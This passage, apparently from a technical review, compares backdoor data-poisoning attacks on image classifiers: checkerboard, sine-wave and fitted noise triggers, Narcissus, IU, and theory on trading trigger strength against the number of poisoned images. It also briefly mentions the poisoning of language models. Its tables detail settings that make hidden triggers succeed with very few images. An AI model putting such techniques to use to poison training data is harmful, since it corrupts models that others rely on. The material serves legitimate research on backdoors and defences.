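| Salt-and-pepper noise: −10 or 10 at random, the same in all colours | about 50% | 4.15% |
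| Pattern fitted to CIFAR-10, colours free to differ | | 10.23% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 48% | 33.93% |
| Horizontal one-pixel stripes | 50% | 58.44% |
| Vertical one-pixel stripes | 50% | 84.01% |
| Pattern fitted to CIFAR-10, brightness only | | 93.48% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 100% | 95.72% |

There is no sign that either kind of noise created a backdoor. An unpoisoned network classified 5.20% of pictures with the checkerboard as airplanes, so a rate of 4.15% could easily occur without poisoning. The random noise was also fainter than the other patterns, typically changing values by about 6 steps instead of 10, so salt-and-pepper noise, which also failed, is the fairer comparison.

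Yang and colleagues used the two fitted patterns to test the assumptions behind the checkerboard, estimating Σ from all 50,000 training images. They started from the direction of least variation, set each value to its positive or negative limit, and then flipped values one at a time as long as the score rose. The pattern fitted with the brightness rule looked like a checkerboard with some irregularities and worked almost as well. The simple model of neighbouring pixels therefore seems to capture what matters about real photographs here.

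The fitted colour pattern is harder to reconcile with the theory. A search that lets colours differ can still choose any brightness pattern, so its best possible score must be at least as high as that of a search limited to brightness. The search may have missed the best pattern, but the one it found probably scored higher than the brightness pattern, yet succeeded only about a ninth as often. The brightness rule was therefore essential to the attack, and the team based it on their view of what networks use as cues, not on the score.

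### Why similar scores gave different results

Salt-and-pepper noise, the block checkerboard and the two kinds of stripes all have about half the neighbour contrast of the single-pixel checkerboard. They also change every pixel by the full 10 steps, so the second sum in the formula is the same for all of them. However, their success rates ranged from 4% to 84%.

Random changes to the images during training probably explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues added the pattern before the training program made these changes. They don't list the changes, but the usual ones for CIFAR-10 are a left-right flip and a shift of up to four pixels in each direction.

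Shifting or flipping a one-pixel checkerboard gives the same checkerboard or its negative, apart from the edges, and the same is true of one-pixel stripes. A checkerboard of 2×2 blocks has eight different versions. A random pattern, though fixed when the attacker adds it, turns into 162, one for each combination of 81 positions and two flips. Over 100 passes, the 20 poisoned images appear 2,000 times in total, so each version of the one-pixel checkerboard would appear about 1,000 times but each version of the noise only about 12 times.

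This explanation fits the order of the noise, the blocks and the stripes, but nobody has tested it by training without the alterations. It also doesn't explain why vertical stripes did so much better than horizontal ones, and Yang and colleagues offer no reason for the difference.

Which patterns a classifier can learn also depends on the network's design. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) gave image networks an artificial task in which the two classes differed along a single direction. A linear classifier could separate the classes, but many advanced convolutional networks had difficulty with some directions, and the difficult directions varied by design. A pattern can therefore be hard for a particular network to learn even if it stands out clearly by a statistical measure.

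The score δᵀΣ⁻¹δ may also underrate some patterns that a network can learn, because it measures how well a weighted sum of pixels can detect the trigger, and a network may detect the pattern in some other way. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) examines patterns that people add to images to stop others from training useful models on them. A linear classifier trained on one set of these patterns classified only 39.58% of them correctly, but a two-layer convolutional network could separate them.

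### When random noise does work

Noise failed in this test, but Chen and colleagues used a random key successfully under different conditions. They gave the poisoned images false labels and got high success rates only with much stronger noise. They also used at least 115 poisoned images whenever they trained the network from scratch, although 11 were enough with a pretrained one.

A third experiment used strong noise with true labels. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) added random noise of up to 40 steps to 5% of the Imagenette training set, or roughly half of the target class. They included this attack as a weak baseline and expected it to fail even with such strong noise, but it succeeded 41.29% of the time.

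The table compares the three experiments on the same scale. The typical change is the root mean square change in pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. The figure for Chen and colleagues assumes a mid-grey picture, and the figure for Luo and colleagues is calculated from their reported PSNR.

| Experiment | Labels | Poisoned images | Typical change in training | Typical change at test | Success |
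|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, random noise | true | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0.64% |
| Yang and colleagues, salt-and-pepper | true | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4.15% |
| Chen and colleagues, λ = 0.1 throughout | false | 115 | 7 | 7 | 3.38% |
| Chen and colleagues, λ = 0.2 throughout | false | 115 | 15 | 15 | 53.74% |
| Chen and colleagues, λ = 0.2, then 0.5 | false | 115 | 15 | 37 | 97.43% |
| Luo and colleagues | true | almost 500 | 38 | 38 | 41.29% |

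The random key also rarely worked for Chen and colleagues at about the strength that Yang and colleagues used, even with false labels and almost six times as many poisoned images. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was at least 85% sure of its answer, which may have lowered their success rate somewhat. Most of their success came from raising the strength.

True labels are probably one reason why Luo and colleagues had less success than Chen and colleagues, despite using more poisoned images and stronger noise in training. Luo and colleagues also took a network already trained on ImageNet and ran only one pass through the poisoned data, so longer training might have produced a stronger backdoor. The networks and photographs differed too, so the table can't show how much each factor contributed. It does show that fixed noise can work with true labels, but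 only partly, and at a strength that would be easy to notice.

### Results on other image collections

Yang and colleagues also tested the checkerboard on three other datasets, including CelebA-8 and IN-100. CelebA-8 consists of celebrity faces sorted into eight classes by whether the person has heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile. IN-100 contains larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They used ResNet18 each time and applied the checkerboard at the same strength in testing as in training.

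| Collection | Picture width | Strength | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Success | Success without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 10/255 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.72% | 5.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 pixels | 10/255 | 50 | 10% | 96.39% | 0.07% |
| CelebA-8 | 64 pixels | 10/255 | 20 | 0.04% | 100% | 0.01% |
| IN-100 | 224 pixels | 16/255 | 520 | 40% | 83.76% | 0.01% |

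Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned network's in all four cases. The choice of target class made little difference, unlike in the early experiments with the ramp. The attack's success rate ranged from 90% to 97% across the ten CIFAR-10 classes and from 79% to 88% across the ten IN-100 classes tested.

With the same numbers of poisoned images and the same maximum change, the sine wave did far worse, succeeding 0.36% of the time on CIFAR-10 and no more than 7.17% on any dataset. It reached 92.5% in a separate CIFAR-10 test that used 500 poisoned images and the sine's published settings. The checkerboard therefore needs far fewer poisoned images and a fainter change than the sine wave.

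That advantage is much smaller on IN-100, where the poisoned images make up 40% of the target class. With 460 poisoned images instead of 520, success fell to 59%. An attacker who supplies a few pictures to a large collection could not carry out this attack, because it requires control over more than a third of one class.

Yang and colleagues say IN-100 is difficult because its pictures are larger and have richer textures, and CelebA-8 is easy because faces have smooth areas. Both explanations fit the score, since an alternating pattern stands out more in smooth pictures, where neighbouring pixels differ less. Resizing may also make IN-100 harder. Training programs for ImageNet photographs often crop and rescale each picture at random, which would blur a pattern of single pixels, but the team doesn't say whether its program did this.

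Resizing would also be a problem for the attacker. The team added the checkerboard to pictures that were already at their final size. If someone later halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, every block contains two lighter and two darker pixels, so the pattern cancels out. An attacker who supplies photographs in other sizes would therefore need to know how the trainer prepares them.

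### Results on other networks

The team repeated the CIFAR-10 attack on five more networks, all trained from scratch with 20 poisoned images at 10/255. Two of them, CCT and ViT-Small, are Transformers, a newer design that splits a picture into pieces and learns how the pieces relate.

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 95.53% | 98.83% |
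| ResNet18 | convolutional | 94.55% | 95.72% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 93.06% | 92.13% |
| MobileNetV3 | convolutional | 92.67% | 89.09% |
| CCT | Transformer | 88.35% | 50.23% |
| ViT-Small | Transformer | 83.81% | 35.77% |

The attack worked much less well on the Transformers. Increasing the number of poisoned images to 100 raised the success rate to 76.06% for CCT and 53.58% for ViT-Small, but both rates were still lower than those for every convolutional network with 20 poisoned images.

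The networks rank in the same order by attack success as by clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues think Transformers learn both the ordinary task and the trigger less well because they need more data than CIFAR-10 provides. The networks' design could also be responsible, since a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so a single filter can detect a checkerboard across the whole picture.

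Results with pretrained networks favour the explanation based on data. The team further trained three networks, which others had pretrained on the full ImageNet, on IN-100 with 520 poisoned images at 16/255. Swin-T, a Transformer, reached 79.21%, close to the convolutional networks ResNet-50 (82.13%) and ConvNeXt-S (84.51%). But Swin-T differs in design from ViT-Small, and the attack used more images and a stronger pattern than on CIFAR-10. A direct test would be to pretrain ViT-Small and repeat the CIFAR-10 attack with the same 20 images.

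## What does fitting the noise pattern to a model add?

The checkerboard comes from a formula and needs no trained network. An attacker can instead use a trained network to search for small pixel changes that push its answers towards the target class. The resulting pattern looks like faint noise and is still the same in every poisoned picture. A fitted pattern may need very few poisoned images, but it can also fool a network that has no backdoor, so some of its measured success may not come from the backdoor.

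### Static and fitted masks on traffic signs

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes a trained network misclassify most of the pictures it is added to. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) adapted this idea to make the network give one chosen answer, and used the resulting pattern as a backdoor trigger.

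Their search starts with an empty pattern v and goes through pictures of one source class, such as stop signs. Whenever the network does not yet assign a picture x to the target class t, the search finds the smallest extra change r for which

f(x + v + r) = t

It then adds r to v and clips any value that exceeds the limit to that limit. With a tight limit, the finished pattern alone rarely makes the network misclassify an image. Training on the poisoned images, which carry false labels, is meant to strengthen the pattern's effect.

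For comparison, the team used a static mask that raises one pixel in every two-by-two block by a fixed amount. Both masks could change a pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. In the hardest setting, the attacker did not know the victim's network or its training images, and fitted the mask to a stand-in (surrogate) network trained on other traffic signs. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five pairs of source and target signs. The training set had roughly 200,000 images.

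| Mask and source of the poisoned images | 4,000 poisoned | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, other images | 22.0 | 48.0 | 54.5 | 50.9 |
| Fitted, other images | 88.1 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Static, victim's training images | 72.1 | 62.9 | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| Fitted, victim's training images | 94.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 97.6 |

The fitted mask outperformed the static mask in every comparison, by the widest margin when the attacker had few images and no access to the training set. But the static mask changes only a quarter of the pixels, while the fitted mask can change all of them, so it can have up to four times the energy. In a separate test, where the attacker poisoned updates to an existing network, a fitted mask limited to 6 steps did about as well as the static mask at 10. Those two masks have more similar energies, so some of the fitted mask's advantage in the table probably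 comes from changing more pixels.

Fitting was also unnecessary on simple pictures such as handwritten digits. A static mask of a single step reached nearly 100% on them with 10 poisoned images, so the team did not try a fitted one.

Later papers sometimes credit these two masks to Zhong and colleagues (2020). For example, Wang and colleagues, who designed the trigger made of small random blocks, describe them under Zhong's name. Zhong was joint first author of the 2018 paper.

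### Making birds look more like birds

*Narcissus* drops both the false labels and the need for a source class. It looks for one pattern δ that makes a surrogate network f_s more confident about pictures that already belong to the target class:

minimise Σₓ L(f_s(x + δ), t), with no value of δ larger than ε

The sum includes only target-class pictures. If the target is "bird", the search is for a noise pattern that raises the surrogate's "bird" score on pictures of birds.

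The attacker needs examples of the target class and a general idea of the task, but no pictures from the victim's other classes. To attack CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the surrogate first on Tiny ImageNet, with no classes in common, and then briefly on CIFAR-10's bird images. Someone who supplies photographs of their own face to a recognition system could similarly train a surrogate on other people's faces from the internet, and then on their own.

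The pattern changed pixel values by at most 16 steps in training, and the researchers tripled that limit to 48 at test time. The table compares this pattern with a blended picture that could change values by up to 51 steps in both training and testing. PubFig is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Collection | Poisoned images | Share of whole set | *Narcissus*, true labels | Blended, true labels | Blended, false labels |
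|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.36% | 1.40% | 77.99% |
| PubFig | 3 | 0.024% | 99.89% | 1.55% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 85.81% | 0.52% | 0.47% |

The surrogate didn't have to resemble the victim closely. Across nine pairings of three network designs, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82% to 100%, and using the same design for both models did not always give the highest rate. A surrogate trained without any CIFAR-10 bird images still gave a success rate of 85.88%.

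Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, also found that universal perturbations remained comparatively effective with few poisoned images. They attribute this to a surrogate model trained on the victim's entire training set, which an attacker who contributes only part of the data wouldn't have. They instead fit the pattern to the publicly available CLIP model.

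### Why a few images may be enough

A linear classifier with weights of +1 or −1 shows how much fitting can matter. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a pattern that moves each of the 3,072 values by 10 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 30,720. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 554 (10 × √3072). The two patterns have the same largest change and the same energy, but the fitted one shifts the score about 55 times as much, before any poisoning.

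*Narcissus* gives a similar explanation for deep networks. Its pattern points towards the inside of the target class, a direction that depends mostly on what the class looks like and little on its boundaries with other classes. Any network that learns to recognise birds should therefore pick up some of the same features. Liao and colleagues likewise suggest that the network already implicitly recognises their fitted mask.

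Fitting the pattern likely helps because it leaves the network less to learn. The benefit can't come from each poisoned image having more influence on training. With true labels, an image has less influence when the network is already confident about it, and a fitted pattern raises that confidence further. *Narcissus* leaves a full theoretical explanation to later work.

An attacker who controls the training has much less need to fit the pattern to a model. Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker is a dishonest cloud service that trains a customer's network, and their random block pattern reached almost 100%. They argue that such an attacker can choose nearly any pattern and then train the network to respond to it.

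### What would a clean network do?

If a fitted pattern works by using features that every network learns, a clean network may respond to it too. A clean-model control tests for this. The researcher trains the same kind of network without poisoned images, adds the same pattern to the same test pictures at the same strength, and counts how many the network assigns to the target class. If the poisoned network assigns 90% of the pictures to that class and the clean one assigns 75%, the poisoning has added only 15 percentage points.

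Liao and colleagues ran a version of this test to show why their attack needed poisoning. They fitted masks with different limits and applied them to traffic signs without planting a backdoor in the classifier.

| Largest change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without poisoning | 1.6% | 28.38% | 74.68% | 90.76% |

The attack used a limit of 10, at which almost all of its success came from the backdoor, though an attacker would hardly need a backdoor at a limit of 40.

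Wang and colleagues offer further evidence that clean networks can be vulnerable. They report that their backdoor did 17% better than two existing methods of fitting a single faint pattern. Those methods plant no backdoor, so they must have fooled ordinary networks more than 80% of the time.

*Narcissus* used a test strength of 48, above the highest limit in the traffic-sign control. It reports a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 network without identifying the trigger or the strength, and the same figure appears in a second comparison with different triggers. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the fitted pattern rarely succeeds on a clean network at strength 48. The traffic-sign results don't directly apply to *Narcissus* either, because Liao and colleagues fitted each mask to the class they attacked, while *Narcissus* never uses pictures from those classes.

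If a clean network responds to the pattern, a defender can't stop the attack by removing poisoned images from the training set, and a backdoor detector that finds nothing wrong with the network may be right.

### The same attacks on equal terms

Yang and colleagues compared their checkerboard with several optimised attacks on CIFAR-10, all of which left the poisoned images with their true labels. In the main comparison, every attack used 20 poisoned images and could change pixel values by at most 10 steps in both training and testing. Attacks that needed a surrogate model used one with the same design as the victim, which should have helped them. In an appendix comparison, each attack instead used 500 poisoned images and the settings from its own paper.

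| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Equal budgets | Published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | one pattern for all pictures | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| Turner and colleagues | distortions that hide the picture's content | 0.57% | 23.12% |
| Invisible Poison | a network that generates triggers | 0.60% | 73.1% |
| COMBAT | a trigger generator along with a surrogate | 6.08% | 92.18% |
| Hybrid | the trigger along with other components | 7.04% | 90.53% |
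| GenBound | poisoned pictures, guided by learning theory | 10.18% | 93.1% |
| Sine wave | nothing | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| Checkerboard | nothing | 95.72% | 100% |

Under equal budgets, none of the optimised attacks came close to the checkerboard. A faint pattern can evidently be easy to learn without being fitted to a model. Most of the optimised attacks also took between about 17 minutes and 28 hours to prepare, while the checkerboard took less than a tenth of a second.

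The 0.53% for *Narcissus* is also far below the 97.36% in its own paper, although the number of poisoned images was nearly the same, at 20 and 25. The obvious difference is that the original pattern was 1.6 times as strong in training and almost five times as strong at test. However, when Yang and colleagues raised the test strength to 15, success only reached 0.97%.

Strength probably isn't the whole explanation. In the original paper, a pattern limited to 2 steps in training still succeeded about 31% of the time. If the researchers tripled it for testing, as usual, its limit was 6 steps, which made it weaker than the pattern that scored 0.53%. The two papers also used different target classes, birds in the original and airplanes in the comparison, and trained their surrogates differently.

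In the appendix, *Narcissus* reached only 50.1% with 500 images, 20 times as many as in the original. The appendix doesn't list the exact settings for each attack, so it isn't clear whether the test pattern was three times as strong as the training one. The attack seems to depend on details that differ between the two papers, so neither result alone is a reliable estimate of its strength.

The equal-budget figures include a clean-model control only for the checkerboard. Yang and colleagues report no such control for the fitted triggers, so we can't tell whether GenBound's 10.18% reflects a weak backdoor or whether a clean model would respond to the trigger the same way.

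### A thousand triggers in one network

Each attack described so far has one target class. *IU*, by Lin and colleagues, plants a different faint noise trigger for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, so attackers can make the classifier output any class they choose at test time. They need access to the training set, the ability to change its labels, and a network already trained on ImageNet.

Poisoning hundreds of images for every class would be conspicuous, so *IU* makes the triggers for similar classes resemble each other. A poisoned image for one class should then also help the victim learn the triggers for similar classes. The method gives each class a code of 50 zeros and ones, based on how the existing network represents it, and links classes whose codes differ in fewer than five places. A link has strength 0.63 if the codes differ in one place and 0.16 if they differ in four. A graph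 network, which passes information along these links, produces all 1,000 triggers together. Its training rewards triggers that make the existing network give the intended answer, and penalises any that lower PSNR below a chosen minimum.

The links matter most when the noise has to be faint. The table gives average success rates in percent on ResNet18 for different PSNR floors, where a higher floor means fainter noise. The attacks poisoned about eight images per class, or 0.62% of the training set.

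| PSNR floor | 26 dB | 28 dB | 30 dB | 32 dB | 34 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links between classes | 83.9 | 62.6 | 15.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Links between similar classes | 93.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 83.4 | 82.0 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.16%, or two images per class, the attack's success rate on ResNet18 was 72.0%. The paper's summary mentions poisoning rates as low as this alongside a success rate of up to 91.3%, but the 91.3% comes from a different run. The next table shows how the success rate changes with the number of poisoned images, for this attack and for an earlier one with visible blended triggers.

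| Attack and victim network | 0.16% poisoned | 0.39% | 0.62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IU*, ResNet18 | 72.0 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| *IU*, ResNet-50 | 79.4 | 90.7 | 93.8 |
| *IU*, Vision Transformer | 5.1 | 57.7 | 75.4 |
| Visible blended triggers, ResNet18 | 0.4 | 74.9 | 92.9 |

*IU* has a large advantage at two images per class but almost none at eight. It also depends on having many classes to link. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it succeeded 23.3% of the time at the lowest poisoning rate.

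Lin and colleagues don't report how often a clean network responds to their triggers. This is a serious gap, because they fitted the triggers to one ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and then attacked another. The Transformer results partly address it. Success on the Transformer rose by 70 points as the number of poisoned images increased, and that rise can't come from a response that existed before poisoning. On ResNet18 the rise was only 22 points, which leaves most of the 72.0% success rate unexplained. Testing an unpoisoned ResNet18 on pictures with the triggers added would show how much the two images per class contributed.

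## How does trigger strength trade against the number of poisoned images?

An attacker who can poison only a few images can often make up for it with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik worked out a budget curve, which gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen attack success rate at each poisoning rate. In their model, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many images needs a trigger ten times as strong if the network's features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if the network learns its own features.

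### The budget curve

The model has two equally large classes of data, each a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with the same spread. The attacker takes a share p of one class, the source class, adds the trigger to these samples and gives them the other class's label, so p/2 of the whole training set is poisoned. The trigger is equally strong in training and testing, and its direction doesn't help to tell the clean classes apart.

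Let s be the trigger's strength in standard deviations, which is its size multiplied by the square root of the separability score δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. When p is small, the required strengths are

fixed features: s = (c/p)^(1/2)

learned features: s = (2c/p)^(1/4)

The constant c depends on the success rate the attacker wants and on how far apart the clean classes lie. If a clean classifier gets 93% of samples right and the attacker wants 90% success, c is about 6.3. The formulas then give these strengths:

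| Share of the source class poisoned | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

An attacker can use a weaker trigger against a network that learns its features than against one that doesn't, and this advantage grows as poisoned images become rarer. The required trigger strengths for the two networks differ by a factor of 4 at the top of the table and by a factor of 13 at the bottom.

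In this example, no trigger strength raises the success rate above about 98.5% for either kind of network, because ordinary variation between samples moves a few triggered ones back across the boundary.

### How training builds a detector

With fixed features, the model is a linear classifier. If a share p of the training samples is poisoned and the trigger moves each of them by s in feature space, training shifts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to p × s. At test time the trigger moves a picture by s again, so the score changes by an amount proportional to ps². With a hundredth of the poisoned images, s has to be 10 times as large to produce the same change in score.

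To represent a network that learns features, Seddik and Seddik add one unit that measures the picture along a direction u and squares the result:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c₀

On clean data, training sets β to zero, so the unit does nothing. Poisoned samples make β negative, with a size proportional to ps². A negative score means the target class, so the unit now detects the trigger. A triggered picture has a component of about s along u, which the unit squares, so the score shifts by an amount proportional to ps⁴. If p is 100 times smaller, s⁴ must be 100 times as large to produce the same shift, which makes s about 3.2 times as large.

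Squaring helps because it exaggerates large values. An ordinary picture typically measures about 1 or −1 along u, which squares to about 1, while a trigger of strength 6 produces a square of about 36.

The formula for learned features assumes that u lines up with the trigger as closely as possible. When the researchers trained u along with everything else, it reached 64% to 95% of the maximum alignment, depending on the trigger's strength. Partial alignment may be enough, because they estimate that the detector has more effect than the linear weights once its alignment exceeds about p^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32% when p is 1% and 10% when p is 0.01%.

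### How well the evidence supports the theory

The paper's text contradicts its own formula by describing high-variance directions as easier for the attacker. Under the formula, a direction with five times the spread needs a change five times as long. The formula is probably right, since it agrees with Flynn and colleagues and with the statistical analysis by Wang and colleagues. Seddik and Seddik ran their experiments along the direction of greatest variance to imitate a stealthy attacker. Under their formula, that direction needs the longest change, although this choice shouldn't affect the exponents.

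Many of the results labelled as real data come from artificial data. The researchers estimated the averages and covariances of pairs of classes, such as ships and birds in CIFAR-10, and drew 10,000 training samples from Gaussian distributions with the same averages and covariances. The fitted exponents were close to the predicted −1/2 and −1/4, which confirms the formulas for Gaussian data but not for photographs. The experiments covered poisoning rates from 1% to 36% of the source class, a 36-fold range, so the hundredfold comparison extends beyond them.

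One set of results doesn't fit the described experiment. With 1% of the source class poisoned at a strength of 1, the attack on handwritten digits succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. Clean accuracy also differed, at 97% for one model and 85% for the other. On two Gaussian clouds with the same spread, a linear rule is the best possible classifier, so the model with the squared unit shouldn't be 12 points more accurate. Either the data weren't Gaussian or the models differed in some other way, and whatever caused the accuracy gap may also have affected the attack.

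A full neural network also needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate when it learned its features than when its features were fixed. This is evidence that the effect goes in the same direction beyond the one-unit model.

They connect their result to a finding that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as its training data grow. The theory only partly explains this, because if the training set grows a hundredfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the poisoned share p falls by a factor of 100 and the trigger still has to become 3.2 times as strong. Wang and colleagues had left open what happens as the poisoned share approaches zero, but they proved that even with a fixed share, the required strength grows slowly with the size of the training set, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. Their standard for success also rises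 with the amount of data, because the backdoored model has to match an increasingly accurate clean one.

### Stronger blends on photographs

Truong and colleagues tested trigger strength on real photographs in 432 training runs. They blended in either a sine wave or a "low-variance" pattern, which they made by keeping only the parts of a picture along directions in which the training images vary little. The poisoned images had false labels and replaced 5% or 10% of the target class. A higher blend ratio could make the attack much more effective, but the attack worked best when people could clearly see the pattern.

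Oddly, one setting with a blend ratio of 1 had a success rate of 0%. At that ratio nothing remains of the original photographs, so all the triggered pictures are identical. The network assigns them all to the same class, so the success rate can only be 0% or 100%.

The team also compared the two patterns at the highest blend ratios it judged not completely obvious, 0.1 for the sine and 0.5 for the low-variance pattern. Across three networks on CIFAR-10, the low-variance pattern succeeded 6% to 55% of the time, compared with 63% to 90% for the sine. A blend ratio doesn't measure the contrast of the pattern itself, so these results don't show which pattern works better at equal strength, even though they seem to contradict the theory that low-variance directions are best.

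For one network on CIFAR-10, the sine trigger remained very effective when only 2% of the target class, about 60 images, carried it. Truong and colleagues worry that an attacker could hide a few strongly altered images in a large dataset, where checking even a fraction of the pictures by hand is impractical.

### Why a stronger training trigger can backfire

The budget curve assumes the trigger has the same strength in training and at test. If the test strength is fixed, making the training trigger stronger eventually hurts the attack.

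Suppose a linear classifier has to move a poisoned picture's score by 10 to give it the false label. If the trigger has a strength of 5 in training, the classifier needs a weight of 2 on the trigger's direction. If the strength is 20, a weight of 0.5 is enough. At a test strength of 10, the weight of 2 moves the score by 20, but the weight of 0.5 moves it by only 5, which is too little for the attack to work.

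The training trigger can also be too weak. Learning it would then require a very large weight, which amplifies ordinary variation in the pictures, so the classifier settles for getting many poisoned pictures "wrong". Flynn and colleagues derived the resulting curve for linear classifiers trained with squared error. If a is the training strength, the average weight on the trigger is approximately

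Aa / (B + Ca²)

where A, B and C don't depend on a. The weight rises almost in proportion to a at first, peaks at √(B/C) and then falls. The best training strength grows roughly as the inverse square root of the poisoned share of the whole set, so an attacker with a quarter of the images should use a training trigger twice as strong. Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply a similar peak for the learned detector, but at a strength that grows only as p^(−1/4).

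Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with ResNet18 on two CIFAR-10 classes when they varied the trigger's strength in training and kept it fixed at test time. The trigger in these experiments was a two-by-two-pixel patch, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show which strength is best for a whole-image pattern.

Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the trigger used in training, in both the theory and the experiment. This fits the face experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the only noticeable drop in clean accuracy came with the faintest blend.

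### Four combinations of training and test strength

In their study of mismatched triggers, Lin and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *IU*) varied the two strengths separately for seven kinds of attack. For each training strength they trained a network, then measured its success rate at a whole range of test strengths. They used four image collections and poisoned 10% of the celebrity faces and 5% of each of the others. The results fell into four regions:

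| Region | Training trigger | Test trigger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not learned | too weak for the network to pick up | also weak | low |
| Matched | strong enough to learn | about as strong | high |
| Generalising upward | strong enough to learn | stronger | high, sometimes higher than when matched |
| Failing downward | strong | clearly weaker | low |

An attack can still work when the test trigger is somewhat weaker than the training one. A network trained with an opaque patch responded to it 99.65% of the time at full opacity and 91.62% at 70% opacity. The attack eventually fails as opacity is reduced further.

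Lin and colleagues say that a backdoor trained with a strong trigger fails on weaker ones because the network "overfits" to the strong trigger. In the neurons that respond to a patch trigger, they found that a stronger patch at test time separated triggered pictures from clean ones more clearly, but a stronger patch in training made the separation worse. This agrees with the linear explanation, in which a network can learn a strong training trigger with less sensitivity to it.

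Patches sometimes broke the upward trend. When the researchers measured a patch's strength by its size, a network trained on a small patch could miss a large one because the two had little overlap. A whole-image trigger avoids this problem because a stronger version has the same shape and covers the same pixels.

### Results for blended pictures and sine waves

The table gives the pairs of strengths that Lin and colleagues report for the two standard whole-image triggers. They don't say whether the blended picture in these runs was Hello Kitty or random noise, both of which they tested elsewhere.

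| Trigger | Training strength | Test strength | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.3 | 99.89% |
| Blended | λ = 0.07 | λ = 0.3 | 98.95% |
| Blended | λ = 0.07 | λ = 0.1 | 94.14% |
| Blended | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | 94.12% |
| Sine | Δ = 20 | Δ = 20 | 96.52% |
| Sine | Δ = 10 | Δ = 20 | 96.51% |

Reducing the training blend from 0.3 to 0.07 lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point at the same test strength. It also cut the largest possible change to a training pixel from about 77 intensity levels to 18. Halving the sine signal's amplitude in training did not measurably change its success rate and would raise the PSNR of the training images by about 6 dB.

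In these pairs, a mismatch between training and test strength makes the training images harder to notice but doesn't make the attack more successful. Lin and colleagues found more generally that, for a given test strength, the attack succeeded most often when the training strength was about the same.

The attacker in these experiments had many poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, they made up 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. If the sine images kept their true labels, as in the original attack, they were half of the target class. So the results don't show how faint a training trigger can be when the attacker supplies only a few images.

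The team also tested the blended trigger in the physical world, although Chen and colleagues had doubted that a whole-image trigger would be practical there. They trained networks on digitally blended images, then photographed scenes through translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities. The attack could succeed when the sheet was more opaque than the training blend but failed when it was less opaque, which gives an attacker using a physical filter a further reason to keep the training trigger faint. Success was generally lower than with digital triggers.

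### Mixing strong and weak training triggers

An attacker who doesn't know how strong the trigger will be at test time can train on triggers of several strengths. Lin and colleagues gave half of the poisoned images a patch at 10% opacity and the other half a more opaque one. They poisoned 10% of the training set in total and recorded the lowest success rate across all the test opacities.

The best attack with a single training opacity had a lowest rate of 10.61%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Mixing training opacities of 0.7 and 0.1 raised the lowest rate to 92.77%. The paper's summary gives the mixture for this result as 1.0 and 0.1, but the detailed results show only 66.98% for that pair.

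All these figures are for a square patch, so they don't show how much mixing would help a blended picture or a sine wave. The linear explanation suggests that it could help, because images with a faint trigger would force the network to stay sensitive to it, while images with a strong one would make the pattern easier to find. Mixing matters most when the trigger must be faint at test time, since an attacker who can freely strengthen it then has little use for mixing.

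### The checkerboard at lower strengths

Yang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images, the strength of their checkerboard trigger in training, and its strength at test time. The poisoned images kept their true labels.

| Collection | Poisoned images | Training strength | Success at equal test strength | Success at a higher test strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10/255 | 95.72% | 99.76% at 15/255 |
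| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 4/255 | 37.47% | 95.92% at 10/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10/255 | 74.41% | 95.87% at 15/255 |
| IN-100 | 520 | 16/255 | 83.76% | 98.14% at 24/255 |
| IN-100 | 520 | 12/255 | 50.34% | 89.21% at 24/255 |
| IN-100 | 460 | 16/255 | 59.23% | 74.18% at 24/255 |

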